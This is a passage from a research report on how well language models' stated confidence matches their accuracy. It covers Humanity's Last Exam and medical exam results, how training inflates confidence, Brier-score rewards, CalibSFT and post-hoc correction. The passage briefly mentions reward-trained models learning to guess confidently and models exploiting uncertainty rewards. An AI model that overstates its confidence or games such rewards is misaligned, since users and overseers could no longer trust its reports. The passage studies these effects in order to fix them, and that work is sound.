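|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
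| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| November 2026 | Second-highest score | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| November 2026 | Highest score | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The 2025 figures come from the *Nature* paper, and the 2026 figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard as it stood in February, May and November.

The leading models' calibration errors have roughly halved, but better accuracy explains much of the fall. The clearest case is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose error of 51 is far below GPT-4o's 89 but only 3 points below the error it would have had by stating 100% confidence in every answer. It must have been very confident in nearly all its answers, including the half that were wrong.

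Other models' calibration error has fallen by more than accuracy alone would explain. GPT-5's error was 25 points below the yardstick, and the model in second place in November had an error of 20, which is 34 points below it. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its RMS error, so the second-place model's confidence averaged at most about 67%. The improvement had begun by August 2025, when the leaderboard included a model with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34. Calibration hasn't closely followed accuracy, since the model with the highest score in November is 8 points more accurate than the runner-up but has nearly twice the calibration error.

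For the newest models, accuracy is easier to find than calibration error. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but does not report its calibration error. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers 2,158 text-only questions, puts Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, and also omits calibration error. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. A model with that accuracy could always state 100% confidence and have a calibration error of only about 20, so an error that is impressive for the runner-up on the full exam would not be impressive on HLE-Diamond.

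### What the filter does to calibration

Contributors could submit a question only if the leading models of the time had failed it. Every question was tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 met these criteria and went to human reviewers.

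This kind of filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. The model in the earlier example answered 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and appeared 80 points overconfident on the 200 it missed. To look calibrated on those 200, it would have had to state 0% confidence on them, but it had no way to distinguish them from the 800 it got right.

Now give the same 200 questions to a second model that played no part in the filtering. Suppose it was also perfectly calibrated at confidence $c$ on the full set, with $c$ again equal to 80%. Its score on the 200 depends on $\varphi$, the correlation between the two models' errors across the 1,000 questions:

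$$P(\text{second right} \mid \text{first wrong}) = c\,(1-\varphi), \qquad \text{gap} = c\,\varphi.$$

If the errors are unrelated, the second model gets 160 of the 200 right and has no calibration gap. With a correlation of 0.5, it gets 80 right and the gap is 40 points. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first model, the gap is 80 points.

A 2026 model probably shares fewer errors with GPT-4o than GPT-4o's contemporaries did, so the effect should have shrunk. Some of it will remain, because questions on topics few people have written about are hard for every model. Later models might also have an advantage, since their developers could see the public questions. A model that learned to recognize the style of this exam could lower its confidence there without being better calibrated elsewhere.

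The filter can't explain all of the calibration error, even for the models that did the filtering. If GPT-4o had been perfectly calibrated on the submitted questions, it would have needed to get about 89% of them right to end up with an error of 89 after the filter. But the filtering models failed on about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, so together they can't have answered much more than 81% correctly, and GPT-4o alone surely answered fewer. GPT-4o was therefore overconfident even before the filter, though the exam exaggerates by how much.

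The test is also fair in one sense, because many of the questions are visibly obscure and a good forecaster should lower its confidence on them. The runner-up did fairly well despite the filter, with an error of 20. But no forecaster could identify the questions that look ordinary and survived only because several models happened to get them wrong.

The exam's organizers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version that they update with corrections. For the September 2026 release, they continued the selection by replacing some easy questions with harder ones. A model's calibration error might therefore differ between the original exam and this version because the questions changed.

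### Wrong answers in the key

The same filter raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a good model will usually disagree with a wrong answer and be marked as having failed the question. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500 questions, had a wrong official answer, and no model ever gave that answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter, along with only about 9,500 sound questions, so 27% of the questions reaching the reviewers would be faulty. Reviewers would catch some, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to check every solution in full.

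The number of remaining errors is disputed, especially in chemistry and biology. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers in those subjects were wrong. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. On that set, the figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Some answers come from the contributors' own laboratory experience, so outsiders can't easily look them up.

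If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows the answer to 60% of these questions will score only about 49%, which adds 11 points to its apparent overconfidence. The corrections by Zhai and colleagues had an effect of about this size, raising seven models' accuracy on the text-only questions by 8 to 12 points and lowering their calibration error by 7 to 10. Claude Opus 4.6's error fell from 40 to 32, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 56 to 49. The models' average confidence hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop in calibration error came from marking more of their answers correct.

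The drop was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, where DeepSeek-V3.2's error fell from 70 to 28. Accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry. These gains could be somewhat overstated, because language models proposed some of the repairs and helped check them. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrected answer key may still favor answers that models tend to give.

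The models were slightly less confident when a question was badly worded or contradictory. Their average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the researchers repaired such questions. A wrong official answer can't lower a model's confidence, because the model never sees it.

### Medical exams

The main medical studies did not select questions for having already defeated models, so they avoid the filter used in HLE. Two of them mostly cover outdated models, but they measured discrimination (whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones), which the HLE leaderboard does not.

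*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions. Each model divided 100% confidence among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, a difference too small to help a doctor decide which answers to check.

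The average combines overconfident and underconfident models. GPT-3.5 was right 49% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64.4% for right answers and 59.0% for wrong ones, one of the two largest differences in the study. If confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the spreads that Omar and colleagues report, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

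Stated confidence did little better in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. They also recorded the token probability of the chosen letter. The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model. Token probability was clearly better for all nine models, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87, against 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

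GPT-4o had the best result on both measures. When the researchers split its answers at the stated confidence that best separated right from wrong, 95% of those above the cutoff were right, compared with 79% of those below it. Splitting by token probability gave 98% and 66%, so token probability was much better at picking out the doubtful answers. The researchers chose both cutoffs using the same questions they scored, so the cutoffs would probably work slightly less well on new ones.

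GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10, which Bentegeac and colleagues take as a good result. But the model was right 89% of the time, so always stating 89% confidence would also score about 0.10. Its token probability scored 0.09. On an exam this easy for the model, a low Brier score doesn't show that its confidence is useful.

Boie, Reis and colleagues tested newer models in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (June 2026). They used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a public set of Indian medical exam questions. Six models answered all 2,000, then rated each answer from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). The ECE figures below are averages over the specialties, and the last column again shows what a model would get by always stating 100%.

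| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Errors of 6 to 13 points are smaller than those on HLE, but high accuracy leaves little room for overconfidence. Gemini 2.5's error was no smaller than it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence, much like Gemini 3.1 Pro's on HLE. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was about half what it would have been if it had always stated 100%, so its confidence reflected its accuracy better than Gemini 2.5's did, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

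The best two results may be close to the smallest calibration error the study could detect. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if all its answers fell into one confidence group. If they fell into groups of 60, 30 and 10, with the same success rate in each, the ECE would be about 0.04.

Calibration also varied by specialty. The ECE, averaged over the models, was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty, which might explain most of the variation. They also did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the newer models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than that of older models.

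A small neurology study suggests that ChatGPT-5's stated confidence does little to predict whether its answers are correct. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used 107 new questions written by neurologists, which no model could have memorized. ChatGPT-5 scored 84.1%, compared with 64.9% for 16 neurology residents. Only the models rated their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation between rating and correctness was −0.09. It got only about 17 questions wrong, so the margin of error is wide, from about −0.28 to 0.10. Even a correlation of 0.10 would mean that the ratings only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. The five-point scale may be part of the reason, since a model that rates nearly every answer 4 or 5 can show little difference in confidence between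 them.

ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions that Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, gave similar results. On average, the best models outscored the best of the chemists who answered some of the questions for comparison. But the models, which are also now old, were overconfident, and for some of them the confidence ratings had no clear relation to whether the answers were right.

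### From known answers to new results

A model's calibration error on one exam poorly predicts its error on another. GPT-4o had an error of 89 points on HLE and 13 on Boie and colleagues' medical questions, while GPT-5 had errors of 50 and 6. The HLE figures are RMS errors and the medical figures are ECEs, but this explains little of the difference. Because the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed 100 points, GPT-4o's RMS error of 89 points on HLE implies an ECE of at least 79 points (0.89² ≈ 0.79).

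Forecasts add another source of error. GPT-5.2's calibration error was 45 on the text-only part of HLE, while on Nel's questions about future events its average confidence was 15 points above its accuracy. On EDB-Bio, the leading models gave biological hypotheses probabilities that were too low, and neither this nor the result on Nel's questions could have been predicted from an exam score.

Predicting an experiment's result requires knowing the science and also estimating how noisy the experiment is, which exam questions don't test. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a drug lowers the activity of a gene, and that it is right 90% of the time when it is that sure. A laboratory then tests the drug in an experiment that would detect a real effect 70% of the time. The chance of a significant drop is about 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the model predicts that result with 90% confidence, it will be 27 points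 overconfident, even though its confidence in the underlying fact was calibrated.

So good calibration on an exam is weak evidence that a model's predictions will be well calibrated. Bad calibration is stronger evidence that they will be badly calibrated, if the exam is unfiltered and its answers are sound. If a model states nearly 100% confidence on every question, including those it gets wrong, a scientist has little reason to treat the same figure as near-certainty when it comes with a forecast.

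A model's ability to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones may carry over from exams to scientific predictions better than its calibration does, since recognizing which topics it knows well helps in both tasks. But Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relation between confidence ratings and accuracy when models predicted experiments. A fair test would give the same models an unfiltered exam and a set of experiments with hidden results, use the same wording to ask for confidence, and compare the AUROCs.

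## Where a model's stated confidence comes from and how training changes it

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B and adds that it is 90% sure. The model may have given the token B a probability of 55%. It generated the "90" as text, because 90 was a likely continuation after the question, the answer and the request for a number, and no step in the calculation copies the 55% into the sentence. The two figures will agree only if training has made them agree, and the usual stages of training do little to achieve this. A model's token probabilities can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does, as Bentegeac and colleagues found for all nine models they tested on medical questions.

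### What each stage of training rewards

The first stage teaches a model to continue text. For each token, the penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If B follows in a share $q$ of similar passages, the average penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. The penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and it pushes token probabilities toward real frequencies. They are frequencies of text, so a popular misconception can get a high probability. On exam questions, though, most written answers are right, and a token probability can come close to the chance of being right.

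The same penalty applies to written statements of confidence, but the model learns something less useful from them, because a person who writes "I'm 90% sure" is describing their own knowledge. A model that imitates such statements perfectly will write "90%" where a person would have, whatever its own success rate on questions of that kind.

Developers then train the model further. In one stage, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the raters favor answers that sound assured, the model will learn to sound assured. In another stage, the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Under either kind of reward, matching frequencies is no longer the best policy. Suppose B has a 55% chance of being the right answer and C has a 45% chance. A model that answers B 55% of the time and C otherwise will earn 0.55² +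 0.45², or 0.505, points on average, while one that always answers B will earn 0.55. The reward therefore pushes the token probability of B toward 100%, although B is still right only 55% of the time.

Written reasoning also inflates token probabilities. A model has usually stated its answer in the reasoning before it writes the final answer, so it gives the answer's tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

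*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early findings, which fit this account. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers, asked whether each was true or false, and used the probability of the word "true" as the confidence. They reached the hopeful conclusion in their title, *Language models (mostly) know what they know*. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that later training had made the model's token probabilities less well calibrated. The same year, Tian and colleagues found that models tuned on human preferences could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence was still too high.

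### How much information the stated number loses

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much information about correctness is lost in the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and these statements had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes that used the model's internal activity scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on which part of the model the activity came from. The probes were trained on 2,000 other questions with known answers, so their scores show that an outside program could extract the information, but not that the model itself was using it.

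In other models, stated confidence preserves the ranking of forecasts, and only the scale is wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. Its stated confidence and a probe ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. But stated confidence was too high. Forecasts made at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those made at 75% were right only 44% of the time. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. On questions from a news source outside the model's usual material, stated confidence also ranked forecasts less well, with an AUROC of 0.587.

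*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B, which at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. One direction in that space predicted how often the model would be right, and another, almost at right angles to the first, predicted the confidence it would state. This shows that no single internal signal produces both. The angle is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because nearly any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, and accuracy and stated confidence could still rise and fall together across questions.

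The most detailed comparison of stated confidence with token probability is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate step, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They compared these ratings with the token probability of the chosen option. In the table, "corrected" means they first adjusted the figures using another 1,000 questions with known answers.

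| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated and corrected | ECE, token probability | ECE, token probability corrected | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

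In Kumaran and colleagues' results, token probability separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did, by 0.10 to 0.20 in AUROC, and no adjustment of the scale can close that gap. The results do not show that token probability is inherently better calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues contrast calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probability, but only the token probabilities in that comparison had been corrected. Before correction, token probability had the larger error in three of the four models, much as Tian and colleagues had found in 2023. After both measures were corrected, stated confidence had the smaller error in all four.

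### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Although stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness, the same experiment suggests that it is related to how a model behaves. When Kumaran and colleagues asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, all four models abstained more often on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. This held for both token probability and stated confidence, and each helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other.

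GPT-4o was not very selective about when to abstain. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about five percentage points.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it answered, pushing it along a direction that separated high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. However, the researchers had defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so a push along this direction would be expected to change the abstention rate almost by construction. The result is therefore less striking than the size of the change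 suggests.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence met a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. They measured confidence as corrected token probability. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was also 80%. DeepSeek came close, reaching that point at a threshold of 76%, compared with 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore abstained far more often than the instruction called for.

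*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with newer models. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later decided whether to pass the answer on to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For four models that answer without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The typical difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers, compared with about 0.02 for token probability. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on tests that included Humanity's Last Exam.

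The rating would predict abstention somewhat better than correctness even if it reflected only evidence about the answer. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below 70, for example, the rating would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only as well as the evidence allowed. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly measures how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The rating may instead combine evidence with noise, and the model's later decision may follow both. Either way, someone who already has the token probabilities learns almost nothing more about correctness from the rating.

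### How much wording changes the number

Small changes in a prompt's wording barely affect a model's stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tested 11 models with ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer stayed the same, stated confidence typically varied by one or two percentage points.

Stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer did, which makes this stability less reassuring. Xia and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times and compared the confidence it gave to different answers. On two of their question sets, the gap in stated confidence between answers with different meanings was only 3 and 7 points larger than the gap between answers with the same meaning. The difference was 17 and 20 points when confidence was measured by the probability of the answer's own text, and 18 and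 25 points with the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend mostly on the question, much like the simulated confidence in their study that ignored the answer.

Instructions about confidence itself have much larger effects. Kumaran and colleagues found that the threshold instruction they had written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold. The response format also matters. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on one set of exam questions, it answered 100 more than 98% of the time. Its ratings on a ten-step scale in words varied enough to analyze.

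*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) uses this effect. It puts each mathematics problem to a model with five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident, and treats the five confidence reports as readings on different scales. It corrects each report with a form of Platt scaling in which every prompt has its own shift and all five share one slope. It then adds up the support for each answer and reserves some probability for the chance that none of the answers is right.

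On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, the full method of Xu and colleagues lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.595 to 0.056 and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with a single neutral prompt. Much of the gain in ranking probably comes from asking several times, because agreement among five ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.81 without using any stated confidence. The gain in calibration depends on problems with known answers, which the method needs to fit its shifts and slope.

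### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

When a model is rewarded only for correctness, a wrong guess carries no penalty. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that the model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure". The reward also ignores the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to make that confidence accurate.

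Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward. With $y = 1$ for a right answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one, and $c$ for the stated confidence, the model earns

$$R=y-(c-y)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected Brier penalty is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, by the formula that shows the Brier score to be proper, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

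The second term is zero when $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to report is the true probability, which gives a reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, a model that reports its confidence correctly can still increase its reward by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

| Chance that the answer is right | Reward for correctness alone | Combined reward, true probability stated | Combined reward, 100% stated |
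|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The training reward penalizes overstated confidence heavily when an answer is doubtful and hardly at all when it is good, so it most strongly discourages the confident mistakes that would do the most damage.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the best possible score is zero, and a model can reach it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, reported at 80%, would score −0.16 on average. The point for correctness removes this incentive, but it is barely large enough. If the Brier penalty counted double, the expected reward for a true report would be $2p^2-p$, which is below zero for every answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so the model would score higher by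 giving a deliberately wrong answer instead.

Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score only if it is bounded, which the logarithmic score is not. If a model received one point for a right answer minus the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score higher on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

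The formula also has the side effect of rewarding a model little for improving its answers to the hardest questions. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases. The weaker incentive on hard questions could matter in a field where most predictions are difficult.

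### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs to make many of the questions hard or impossible to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
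|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The combined reward lowered the ECE on familiar questions to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Igoe and colleagues had similar success training Ibis0 on biological outcomes with proper scoring rules.

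In the row for correctness alone, training lowered the ECE on familiar questions from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose, and raised it on the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed. These results only partly support the common statement that such training damages calibration. In both settings, however, the trained model's ECE and AUROC are what it would have scored by stating 100% confidence every time. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model whose ECE after training on correctness fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects.

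Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze what might be wrong with its answer before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward reached 0.09 without this analysis and 0.03 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

An average error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On those questions, the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%. When Damani and colleagues repeated the training with mathematics problems, the second model ranked answers better on familiar problems than the model trained with the combined reward (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but slightly worse on other subjects. None of the tests involved predicting the result of an experiment.

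### Why the training stalls in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so rewarding an accurate confidence of 30% has no effect if the model never states 30%. Wang and colleagues found that, before any confidence training, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong.

Their analysis treats each possible confidence as an option that the model chooses with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating value $i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all values, the push that training gives to value $i$ is

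$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Training pushes the model only weakly toward a value it rarely chooses, however good that value would be. Suppose the true probability is 30%, and the model states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other. The push toward 30% will be about 25 times weaker than if the model chose the two values equally often. Damani and colleagues used 32 answers per question, and about 72% of batches that size would contain no answer stating 30%.

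After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, the model still usually stated one of a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They write that AUROC did not improve during the training, but their final results show it rising from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics. The training therefore improved how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but the model used too few values to show how much harder some problems were than others.

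Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with the whole range first:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong.
3. The researchers select equal numbers of answers for every target value.
4. The model learns the target confidence from all of these answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

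On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the target confidence is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The average target is still 40%, so training on these targets teaches the model to separate right answers from wrong ones without raising its confidence overall.

Adding this preparation before training with the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. It also raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. The preparation improved results with four other training methods too, but used alone it lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so it is useful only as a first step.

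*UCPO*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, addresses another weakness, that models can exploit rewards for uncertainty. Its method scores confident and uncertain answers separately and adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model improves.

### A failed attempt to teach confidence from repeated answers

Cacioli tried a method that takes less compute and needs no reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli used the share of correct answers to set the confidence that the model should learn to state for each question, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli preregistered the plan and the success criteria.

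The attempt failed, lowering AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The training set included only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with a low confidence target, so the model learned to state 95% almost every time. The filtered set was an extreme case of the shortage of low values that Wang and colleagues describe.

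Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan, and AUROC reached 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not just from more training. But the new model stated only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave at 5% and 77% of those at 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18, and its accuracy remained about 7 points below the original model's. The result has not yet been replicated.

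Cacioli describes the targets as self-consistency, which usually means agreement among a model's answers. But these targets are based on how many of the answers are correct. Calculating them requires an answer key, so a laboratory could not produce them for experiments that nobody has run.

### Correcting the numbers afterward

The alternative to training is to adjust the model's confidence values after it produces them. For token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. GPT-4o needed a constant of 4.1, which, with only two options, would reduce a probability of 99% to about 75%. DeepSeek needed 29.3, which would reduce 99% to about 54%, a sign of how extreme its token probabilities had become.

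For stated confidence, they used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated value with a success rate estimated from past answers and never gives a higher stated value a lower rate. Like Platt scaling, which worked well for the commercial models on EDB-Bio, it cannot reverse the order of two answers, but it can give neighboring values the same rate.

The correction can therefore give a poor signal an excellent calibration score. After correction, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.001, the lowest in the table, but its AUROC stayed near 0.55. Most of the corrected confidence values must lie within several percentage points of the overall success rate of 64%, so they are little more useful than a forecast of 64% every time.

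Training can improve the ranking as well as the scale, but it requires access to the model's weights and far more data. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions with known answers, whereas Kumaran and colleagues fitted their corrections on 1,000. The second model in the experiment by Damani and colleagues can also improve the ranking, because it receives the question and the full answer instead of only a number. It leaves the first model unchanged but also needs labelled examples.

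A correction can also stop working when the prompt's wording changes. Xu and colleagues' method needs a separate shift for each prompt, so a laboratory that rewords its request for confidence should recheck the correction. Similarly, training with the combined reward worked much less well on unfamiliar questions.

The best way to improve a model's stated confidence depends on what is wrong with it. The forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* already ranked its forecasts as well as a probe of its internal activity did, so a correction fitted to past forecasts could fix most of the problem. GPT-4o's confidence ratings on factual questions barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A laboratory using a model like that would need a different source of confidence, such as token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers. All the training experiments described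 here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much the same training would improve the stated confidence of the leading commercial models.

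## How well calibrated human experts are

People who predict scientific results are seldom perfectly calibrated either (on the diagonal of a reliability diagram), though weather forecasters come closest.

### Weather forecasters and quick feedback

In 1906, the government astronomer of Western Australia, W. Ernest Cooke, published results for 1,951 weather predictions, each with a grade for how sure the forecaster was. Of the predictions graded "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 93.8% at the middle grade and 78.7% at "doubtful". Predictions with higher grades came true more often, but few readers would have guessed that "doubtful" predictions came true about four times in five.

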